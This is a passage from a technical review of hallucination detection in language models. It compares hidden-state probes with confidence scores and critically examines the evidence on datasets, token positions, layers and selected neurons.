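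When each question has one correct and one false answer, recognising the question lowers the probe's test score if the pair is split between training and test. The test item closely resembles a training item with the opposite label, so a probe that has partly memorised the training item will tend to get the test item wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports this effect for pairs of prompts in which a passage either agreed or conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B, a random split gave an accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, while keeping the pairs together gave 0.56. If Aiersilan or Lee and colleagues did separate pairs, their AUCs are probably a little too low. Lee and colleagues' random-label control, which gave 0.500, would not reveal the problem, because shuffling the labels also removes the opposite labelling within pairs.

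The synthetic dataset is an exception. It has 200 true items but only 78 facts (30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 literary works and 8 planets), so many facts must appear more than once with the same true answer. Under a random split, a probe could learn that "Paris" after a prompt about France's capital is labelled true and then be tested on the same pairing. This repetition may partly explain the AUC of 1.000.

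### What the mean difference contributes

Lee and colleagues compared several linear classifiers on the same hidden states to find out how much of the probe's performance comes from the mean difference d. They averaged the results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four further dimensions | 0.891 |
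| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Probe after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Shrinkage discriminant analysis uses the formula S⁻¹d from the Gaussian case. The difficulty is estimating S, which has millions of entries, from a limited number of examples. Shrinkage blends the noisy estimate with a much simpler matrix, in which every direction has the same variance, and the blend has a stable inverse. Lee and colleagues then asked how much of the distance between the mean difference and the best probe this method covers:

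(0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.086 / 0.118 ≈ 73%.

They conclude that the probe's advantage comes mostly from handling the covariance well rather than from a complicated boundary. That makes sense in a supplied-answer test. Both answers to a question share its topic, so if the data include both answers to every question, the topic's direct contribution cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. The topic still adds noise, because hidden states differ between questions mainly for reasons unrelated to truth. The probe's weights can cancel this noise, as they did in the two-coordinate example.

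The 73% figure depends on measuring the improvement in AUC. AUC cannot exceed 1, so equal gains in AUC represent larger gains in separation as the scores rise. Under the Gaussian formula, AUCs of 0.834, 0.920 and 0.952 correspond to class means about 1.37, 1.99 and 2.35 standard deviations apart. Measured in standard deviations, shrinkage accounts for about 63% of the increase from the first value to the last. The remainder can't come from a curved boundary, since logistic regression is linear. Lee and colleagues also trained a neural-network probe with 256 hidden units, and it scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine conditions.

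The strength of the penalty mattered more than the type of classifier. On the chat versions of the models, logistic regression with scikit-learn's default of C = 1 had an average AUC of 0.935, against 0.957 with C = 0.001. Eleven more elaborate designs did worse, scoring between 0.680 and 0.890. One of them joined the hidden states of three layers into a single vector and reached 0.870, although one of the three, the middle layer, scored 0.941 by itself. The combined vector included everything in the middle layer, so the loss must come from fitting roughly 8,000 additional weights.

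The equal-means theorem in *LEACE* predicts the 0.499 in the last row for any labels, so the collapse can't help decide whether the mean shift is a genuine hallucination signal or an artefact of length or style. Lee and colleagues nevertheless list the collapse among five reasons for believing that the signal is genuine.

### Larger models and smaller sets of neurons

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the AUC at the best layer rose from 0.865 for Qwen2-0.5B to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B, and it increased with model size within every series. On HaluEval, the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.965 between the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-3.1, and from 0.972 to 0.968 between the 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. These drops contradict their description of the increase as monotonic across all families.

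Much of the improvement comes among the smaller models. Qwen2.5 gains 0.037 on TruthfulQA between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.020 between 7 and 32 billion. Chat training adds less, raising Llama-3.1-8B's average over the three datasets from 0.951 to 0.959. Qwen2-0.5B has an AUC of 0.926 on HaluEval even though a model of that size has memorised relatively few facts, so either the task requires little stored knowledge or the probe is using something other than truth.

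Lee and colleagues also tested how many neurons a probe needs, where a neuron means one coordinate of the hidden state. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, kept the top ones and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. The average AUC was 0.950 with all the neurons, 0.933 with 200 (about 5% of the total) and 0.896 with 50.

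Information about hallucination seems to be spread well beyond those 200 neurons, and many neurons seem able to replace one another. A probe on 100 neurons picked at random had an AUC of 0.840, slightly more than the mean-difference direction gets from the whole hidden state. When Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five folds of the data, only four of the top 20 neurons appeared every time. They also point out that a neuron can be useful to a probe without affecting the model's behaviour, if it reflects other neurons that do.

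### Supplied errors and the model's own

Together, these tests are good evidence that transformers from several families represent supplied true and false answers differently, and that a linear classifier can detect the difference. How much of that difference concerns truth depends on the dataset. However, the models did not produce the false answers themselves. Llama-3.1-8B is very unlikely to name Berlin as the capital of France, so a probe can flag "Berlin" without recognising anything like the state the model is in when it makes a mistake.

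Lee and colleagues rightly limit their claims to supplied answers, since their mean-difference direction had an AUC of only 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. An easier test is to train a new probe on the model's own answers. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using a probe modelled on Aiersilan's and answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.646 on questions about scientists to 0.873 on trivia. They used different benchmarks from Aiersilan, so their scores may be lower partly because the questions were harder.

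## Probe AUC when the model writes the answer

Probes usually score lower on answers that the model wrote itself than on a benchmark's ready-made answers. A simple confidence score also often beats them on the model's own short answers. This score is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, and it needs no training or hidden states. Lee and colleagues found that a score of this kind was close to useless on supplied answers, with an AUC of 0.533.

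### Probes against confidence in seven models

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The paper's steering test corrected no model's errors, but the detection results can be judged separately. Each model answered the same 500 TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most likely next token. An answer counted as correct if it matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.

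Roy and colleagues saved hidden states at the end of the prompt (position 0) and the beginning of the answer (positions 1 to 4). They used principal component analysis to reduce each state to between 97 and 184 components, then fitted logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. Their confidence baseline was the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length.

| Model | Parameters | Answers correct | Best probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Probe AUC at end of prompt |
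|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

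Confidence had the higher AUC in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but that model's AUCs in the results table differ by 0.101. The table's figure is safer to use because every gap in the table matches the AUCs it was calculated from.

With 500 questions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.025 to 0.04. The gaps for the two largest models are therefore probably real, but the gaps of 0.023 to 0.043 for the three mid-sized models could be due to chance. So could the probe's small lead in the two smallest models, which got only 66 and 48 questions right.

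The comparison is uneven. Taking the best of five positions at the best layer slightly inflates the probe's AUC. But the confidence score covers the whole answer, while the probe uses a hidden state from near the answer's start. A probe at the answer's last token, where Aiersilan and Lee and colleagues put theirs, might have done better. A more flexible classifier would not have helped much, since a neural-network probe raised the AUC by only about 1%.

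### Before the first answer token

Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the model has written anything, which they say output-based methods cannot do. They also report that the probe works best at position 0 in some of the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, its AUC fell from 0.663 at position 0 to 0.580 at position 4 (p = 0.012), and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 (p = 0.038).

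Neither drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Roy and colleagues write that the drop in Pythia-1.4B remains significant under the Holm-Bonferroni method, but with seven tests that method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The results table also fits poorly with a peak at position 0, because the best probe beats the end-of-prompt probe in every model (0.726 against 0.663 in Pythia-1.4B). Unless the two figures come from different layers, the best probe in Pythia-1.4B is at position 1, 2 or 3.

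An early warning requires only an AUC above 0.5 at position 0, even if the AUC peaks at another position. The five larger models meet this condition, but their AUCs there are between 0.603 and 0.663, so the warning is weak.

A probe is also probably not the only source of this early signal. The model converts the end-of-prompt hidden state directly into probabilities for the first answer token, so anyone running the model can measure how spread out those probabilities are (their entropy) before it chooses a token. Roy and colleagues measured entropy only as an average over the finished answer, so their results don't show whether the probe beats first-token entropy, which is available at the same moment.

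The wording of the question can also predict errors without a probe. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text behind the RedPajama models and counted how often the phrases in each question occur there. On open-domain questions, including TriviaQA, these counts predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's errors with an AUC of about 0.6, close to what Roy and colleagues got from end-of-prompt hidden states in other models. The model tended to answer questions with familiar wording correctly. The counts did not help on CoQA, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The average log-probability of the answer was the best single predictor on all three datasets.

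*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) directly compares a hidden-state probe with prompt features. The probe predicted whether an answer would be correct only about 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt-based baseline, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the variation between cross-validation folds. The models answered 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions in three categories correctly, so the category alone is a useful predictor of correctness. A probe on the end-of-prompt state may similarly be detecting hard kinds of question, without any information about the particular fact.

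### Why a model's own errors are harder to detect

The errors a model writes are ones to which it assigned relatively high probability, and it may have learned some of them from false statements in its training text. Its internal state could then be much the same when it repeats a falsehood as when it states a fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the general point that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and that the model need not represent this relation.

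Testing a probe on the model's own answers also removes a difference in authorship. In HaluEval-QA, for example, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and surface features alone can identify most of them. When one model writes both the correct and the false answers, they share a style, so a probe has fewer such cues.

Two studies found that probes trained on supplied errors do poorly on errors the model makes itself. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on tasks where the output has to agree with a source. The model generated some of the hallucinations, and people edited others into reference texts. Probes trained on the edited hallucinations did poorly on the model's own.

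Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a mean-difference direction from 50 multiple-choice science questions and used it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, against 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the format, since the direction came from short answers and the model wrote sentences of varying length. But the test also changed the subject matter and who wrote the answers, so we can't tell from it which change mattered most.

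Labeling errors are another reason for lower scores. A benchmark's answers come already labeled, but a person or an automatic grader has to mark the answers a model writes. Exact matching rejects "the Battle of Hastings in 1066" if the reference is "Battle of Hastings". Substring matching accepts it, but also accepts an answer that hedges by naming Hastings among several battles.

The effect on the AUC is easy to calculate if the marking errors are unrelated to the probe's score. Let a be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are in fact hallucinated. Then

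measured AUC − 0.5 = (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If one label in ten is wrong in each class, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.86. This much label noise could explain much of the gap between Aiersilan's scores and the better own-answer scores, but it could not explain AUCs in the 0.60s.

Recognising hard questions helps the probe in an own-answer test, but not in a supplied-answer test with complete pairs. This may partly explain the AUC of 0.873 that Tong and colleagues obtained on trivia.

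### Long answers, where the probe wins

The best evidence for probes on a model's own output comes from long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write detailed responses with many entities, their term for names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity as supported or hallucinated, and entities it found too little information about counted as hallucinated. The linear probe is applied to every token's hidden state at about 95% of the model's depth, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

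They compared the probe with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity and entropy use the token probabilities, while semantic entropy samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings vary. The table gives the best of the three in each case.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: best baseline | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
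| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long, medical) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

On long answers, the probe leads by 0.09 to 0.23, far more than chance could explain. On TriviaQA, entropy beats the linear probe in the 8B model, consistent with the pattern Roy and colleagues found, but loses by 0.106 in the 70B model. The finding that confidence is the better detector therefore doesn't hold for every large model, even on trivia.

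Token probabilities probably do worse in long text because they also reflect the choice of wording. A low probability in a one-line answer mostly means the model is uncertain about the fact, but in the middle of a paragraph it may mean only that the sentence could have continued in many ways. This cannot be the whole explanation, since semantic entropy should not depend on wording, and its AUC was no higher than 0.72 on LongFact.

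Another part of the gap may come from the probe being trained on thousands of labelled responses, while none of the three baselines was trained. For example, if invented citations are more common than invented place names, a trained classifier can learn that from the text alone. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels, with the words and token probabilities as input.

Errors in the labels limit the AUC that a probe can reach. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If half of all entities were hallucinated, those rates would make a about 0.84 and b about 0.19. By the formula above, even a perfect detector would then have a measured AUC of only about 0.82, and no other share of hallucinated entities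 would raise that limit noticeably.

The linear probes score above it. A variant that also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, reaches 0.905 on LongFact with the 70B model. Either the labels on real responses are better than the planted errors suggest, or the labelling mistakes are partly predictable from the hidden states. In the second case, the probe has partly learned to predict Claude's fact-checking mistakes, and its AUC overstates how well it detects hallucination.

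Obeso and colleagues also tested their LoRA detectors on text from other models. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the detector's own model. A detector has no access to the internal states that produced another model's text, so most of what it uses must be recoverable from the text and the knowledge stored in its own model. These detectors are therefore less likely to depend on a signal that exists only inside the model that produced the hallucination. All the detectors also performed worse on text from larger models, as one would expect if a small model lacks facts that a larger one has stored.

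The scores are still modest for practical use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe catches 59% of hallucinated ones in the 8B model's LongFact responses and 65% in the 70B model's. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA detectors to stop a model whenever a token's score rose too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers.

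Han and colleagues (2025) also used lightweight probes to assess the factuality of long text in models with up to 405 billion parameters, and compared the probes' accuracy and compute use with those of methods that sample repeatedly.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) studies OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B, which has 128 plus one that is always active. Its detector, InnerExpert, takes 1,360 or 4,470 summary numbers per token as input rather than raw hidden states. These numbers measure properties such as how evenly the router spreads its choices and how much the chosen experts' outputs agree.

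Another language model, GLM-5.1, produced the labels by comparing each answer with reference evidence and marking the hallucinated passages. InnerExpert was trained on news questions from 2024 and 2025 and tested on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other datasets. The best version, which uses boosted decision trees, had an average AUC of 0.882 for whole answers from OLMoE and 0.912 for those from Gemma. The best averages for single tokens were only 0.762 for OLMoE and 0.753 for Gemma, so locating an error within an answer is evidently much harder than detecting that the answer contains one.

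For the news questions and one other dataset, the model answered each question twice, once with the evidence in its prompt and once without. Answers written without evidence are more likely to be false, so a detector can score well on these datasets by detecting whether the prompt included evidence. This makes the whole-answer scores less impressive, but it can't explain all of the high ones, because Gemma's highest AUC, 0.974, was on TruthfulQA, which came without evidence.

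The perplexity baseline had an average AUC of 0.172 on OLMoE because it ranked the answers almost backwards, with hallucinated answers tending to have lower perplexity than correct ones. Reversing the score gives an average of 0.828, and 0.949 on the NQ-Open questions, where InnerExpert's best version reached 0.926. Knowing to reverse it would require some labelled answers, but InnerExpert had those too. On Gemma, perplexity ranked answers in the expected direction but was weak, with an AUC of 0.608, so InnerExpert's lead there is much more convincing.

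### What the hidden state adds to the output

A probe that has a lower AUC than confidence can still be useful if it catches errors that confidence misses. Roy and colleagues recommend combining the two but did not try it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested a combination in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using a much stronger baseline than a single confidence score. They trained five classifiers, one each on the answer chosen, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a set of generation signals that included token scores and agreement between repeated samples. A second-stage classifier combined the five predictions. They then added a hidden-state probe's prediction as a sixth input and measured the change in AUC.

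The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. On this task, the hidden state added only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. In the other, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the hidden state added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.

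The tiny gain on identifiers reflects the task more than the probe. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifier had an AUC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The same identifier could also appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could remember which ones were fake. The multiple-choice gains are more informative. When Li and colleagues gave the Llama baseline the model's full response as well as the text of the chosen option, the gain shrank to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). The hidden state therefore contained some information about errors that was missing from a thorough description of the output, though much less than the probe's score alone would suggest.

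The hidden state also outperformed the output in another multiple-choice test, in which Armstrong and colleagues scored the four options to each science question separately. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, their hidden-state direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer's text. This baseline is a single untrained score, much simpler than the combined score Li and colleagues used.

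Armstrong and colleagues had their largest gains on TruthfulQA. Choosing the option with the highest log-probability was right 29% to 40% of the time, while choosing by a direction fitted to that benchmark was right 72% to 81% of the time. TruthfulQA's wrong answers imitate common human mistakes, and a model trained on human text is likely to assign them high probability. Hidden states may therefore help most when the output probabilities are misleading. But the benchmark supplies these answers, so the direction could also reflect how the false answers are phrased.

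*Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives better evidence that hidden states can hold information missing from a model's answers. Linear models trained on the hidden states of only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The advantage persisted in a version with no labels for the statistic being estimated, which suggests that the labels were not just correcting a consistent bias in the model's answers. However, the paper compared the linear models with the text answers, not with the token probabilities, which might have held some of the same information.

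## Where the signal sits: token, layer and neurons

A high AUC shows that some hidden state contains information about errors. Many papers also say which token, layer or set of neurons contains that information. However, the place where a probe reads it most easily may differ from where the model computes it, and from where a change would alter the answer.

### Which token to probe

If a model names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then writes several more sentences about the city, a last-token probe reads the state at the end of those sentences, although whether the answer is right depends on "Hartford". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues call the words that decide whether an answer is correct "exact answer tokens". They had an instruction-tuned model find these tokens in answers of unrestricted length, then trained linear probes at these tokens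 and at three standard positions, using validation data to choose the layer for each position.

| Model | Questions | End of prompt | Second-last token | Last token | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
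| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.18. For Mistral on TriviaQA, probing the last token gave a lower AUC than probing the end of the prompt, before the model had generated an answer.

Part of this gain does not come from hidden states. Orgad and colleagues also tested a confidence score, the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) in the answer. Restricting it to the exact answer tokens raised its AUC from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral on TriviaQA, and from 0.75 to 0.89 for Llama on Math. On Winobias, which tests whom a pronoun refers to, the restriction did not raise the confidence score's AUC, but it raised the probe's by 0.07 to 0.10, so the hidden state at the answer seems to add information there. A deployed detector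 would also need a way to find the answer tokens, which in this experiment took a second model.

The token just after the exact answer worked about as well as the answer's own last token, so the last token is usually a reasonable choice for one-line answers. It is a poor choice when the answer comes early in a long text, when the text makes several claims, or when the model drifts off topic or repeats itself. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that such drift or repetition frequently corrupts the last token's state. It probes the end of the first sentence instead, because models often state their answer there. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, which avoids relying on one position but mixes the decisive word's state with those of the other tokens.

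A probe at the end of the prompt can only estimate risk, which *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines as the probability that an answer sampled from the model will be wrong. Even a perfect estimate has a limited AUC. Suppose the risk is 80% for half the questions and 20% for the other half. If we pick one hallucinated and one correct answer at random, the hallucinated one has the higher risk 64% of the time, and the risks tie 32% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and no end-of-prompt probe could achieve a higher one. This limit disappears when the model always picks the most likely token, as in Roy and colleagues' test, because the prompt then determines the answer.

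Mrykhin and Malykh also tested a detector that inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input. When applied before the answer, this detector beat an ordinary linear probe at the second-last token in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Much of the useful information is evidently available before the model writes anything. But we can't tell from this comparison which position is better, because the trained vectors change the hidden states. They also raised the AUC at the second-last token, by up to 0.113.

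Position also matters within a hallucinated passage. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. It measured the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token. Entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUC close to 0.8, but the AUC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so most hallucinated tokens were hard to detect. Later tokens are probably harder to detect because earlier ones make them predictable, as when a matching surname follows a wrong first name.

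This result concerns output probabilities, and Snel and Oh leave hidden states to future work. Their comparison may also overstate the signal at the first token, because the non-hallucinated tokens include many that continue a word or phrase, where entropy tends to be low whether or not the content is true. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of false names and dates with those of correct ones.

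Hidden-state probes can also do badly when every token is scored. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.543 to 0.574 for linear probes applied token by token, against 0.770 to 0.833 for a detector that uses no hidden states. A search over all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat found none where the probes worked well. The paper's conclusion that the model does not "know" it is hallucinating is too strong, because Obeso and colleagues' linear probes reached about 0.85 on long answers. In their study, one high-scoring token was enough to flag an entity, whereas a token-by-token test also penalises the probe for missing the entity's other tokens. The two studies also used different models and labels, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

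### Why the best layer need not be the origin

The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever layer 10 writes is still part of the hidden state at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. A probe at layer 20 can therefore read something that layer 10 computed. The AUC may differ greatly between layers 10 and 20 even if no layer in between computes anything new about the answer.

This can happen when a later layer puts the information into a form that a linear probe can use. In the earlier example where only the product of two coordinates separated the classes, a layer that wrote this product into a third coordinate would raise the probe's AUC from 0.5 to 1, even though the hidden state already determined the label one layer earlier.

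Attention can also move information between tokens. The model might compute at an earlier token, by layer 8, that "Hartford" fits the question, and copy this to the last token only at layer 15. Last-token probes would then perform best around layer 15, and a researcher who probed only the last token would place the signal's origin seven layers too late.

A fall in AUC is equally ambiguous. If the class means lie two standard deviations apart along the probe direction, the AUC is about 0.92. If the next layer then adds unrelated content that doubles the variance along that direction, the AUC falls to about 0.84 even though the signal is intact, unless the probe can use other parts of the state to subtract the added noise.

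Often no single layer is clearly the best. On HaluEval-QA, Aiersilan found that the AUC for Llama stayed at about 0.998 from roughly layer 12 to layer 24, and he called the choice of best layer on the synthetic facts "arbitrary". Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found similar instability in models answering medical questions. They measured neuron activity in two ways at two neighbouring token positions. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the best layer was 2, 3, 8 or 10 depending on the combination of measure and position, but the four AUCs differed by less than 0.002.

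Reading every layer at once also adds little. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small attention network on the last-token states of all layers together. Across five models, its average AUC was only 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the final layer. Most of the information in earlier layers that could help detection was therefore still readable in the final layer.

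To look for the origin, a researcher could start by splitting up the probe's score. For a probe with weights w, the score of the hidden state h(L) after layer L is, apart from a constant,

w·h(L) = w·(embedding) + w·(output of layer 1) + … + w·(output of layer L).

The largest terms show which layers write most along the probe direction, but those layers may only be translating a result computed in earlier layers.

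Finding which parts of the model contribute to the probe's signal requires an intervention, such as activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, one it answers correctly and one it gets wrong. In one run, they replace the output of a single attention or feed-forward part, at a single token, with its output from the other run. Replacing the whole hidden state would be less informative, since the hidden state includes everything the earlier layers computed. If the replacement shifts the probe score at later layers, that part contributes to the signal, and if it also changes the answer, the model uses what the part provides. The researcher needs many pairs to check that the shift follows correctness and not just the topic. Even then, patching could miss two parts that compute the same thing, because replacing either one alone might have little effect.

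### A few neurons or many

In papers that look for individual neurons, "neuron" usually refers to a unit inside the feed-forward part of a layer. Each neuron's activation is a number that multiplies a fixed vector, and the feed-forward part adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues' 200 neurons, by contrast, were coordinates of the hidden state itself.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict hallucinations. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of the feed-forward output at the answer tokens and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They call the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". The paper's percentages work out to roughly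 nine of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B.

In six models, classifiers trained on these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA, 14 to 20 percentage points better than classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. They also beat the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions, despite being trained only on trivia. The clear failure was the Llama-3.1-8B classifier on questions about invented things, which was 43% accurate, worse than guessing.

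Vankadaru and colleagues found a different pattern when they increased the number of neurons. They trained probes on the neurons of one layer in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 21,000 answers per model to four sets of medical questions. Choosing the individually most predictive neurons helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50. With about 300, randomly chosen neurons worked about as well.

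The table gives their AUCs on the four datasets combined. The last column, calculated here from the paper's counts, gives the AUC of a detector that ranks questions only by the error rate of the dataset they come from.

| Model | Selected neurons | All neurons in the layer | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.719 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
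| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.667 |

In every model, a probe trained on 500 random neurons did nearly as well as one trained on the selected neurons, and better than one trained on the full layer. The full-layer probe has thousands more weights to fit, which also hurt Lee and colleagues' three-layer probe.

The last column weakens the result for two of the models. Meditron got 74% of the questions in one dataset wrong and 5% in another, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a question came from, and this may be easy to do even with random neurons. Within the two sets of exam questions, Meditron's probes had AUCs of only 0.612 and 0.582. The evidence from Llama is much better, since its probe scored far above the dataset baseline and its AUCs within single datasets ranged from 0.785 to 0.974. Comparing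 random and selected neurons within each dataset would show how far the finding depends on pooling the datasets.

Redundancy can explain why both studies find predictive neurons. Suppose many neurons reflect the same underlying signal s, and each neuron's activation is a·s plus its own independent noise with variance 1. Let s have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and let the class means be 1.6 apart. Averaging k such neurons gives a score whose class means are

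1.6 / √(1 + 1/(k·a²))

standard deviations apart. The formula for AUC under Gaussian classes then gives these values for neurons that reflect the signal strongly and weakly.

| Neurons averaged | Strong, a = 1 | Weak, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Selection matters a great deal with ten neurons but not with 300. By then the independent noise has mostly averaged out, and strong and weak neurons do equally well because both are limited by the noise in s itself. Gao and colleagues compared small sets, where selection should help, and Vankadaru and colleagues extended the comparison to sets large enough that the advantage disappeared. Neither result implies that the selected neurons are the only ones that carry the signal.

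The L1 penalty makes it easy to draw that conclusion by mistake. When several neurons are highly correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-Neurons procedure with some changes on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Nine neurons were enough for an AUC of 0.811 on Gemma's TriviaQA answers. But of the 22 neurons they examined across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the procedure had not selected. When they switched to an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons selected with L1 were still among the top-ranked ones.

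Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, refitted such classifiers with different random seeds and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 between the selected sets of neurons. Two sets of equal size with that similarity share about 64% of their neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi reasonably interpret this overlap as evidence of a genuine signal, but about a third of the selected neurons would change on a rerun.

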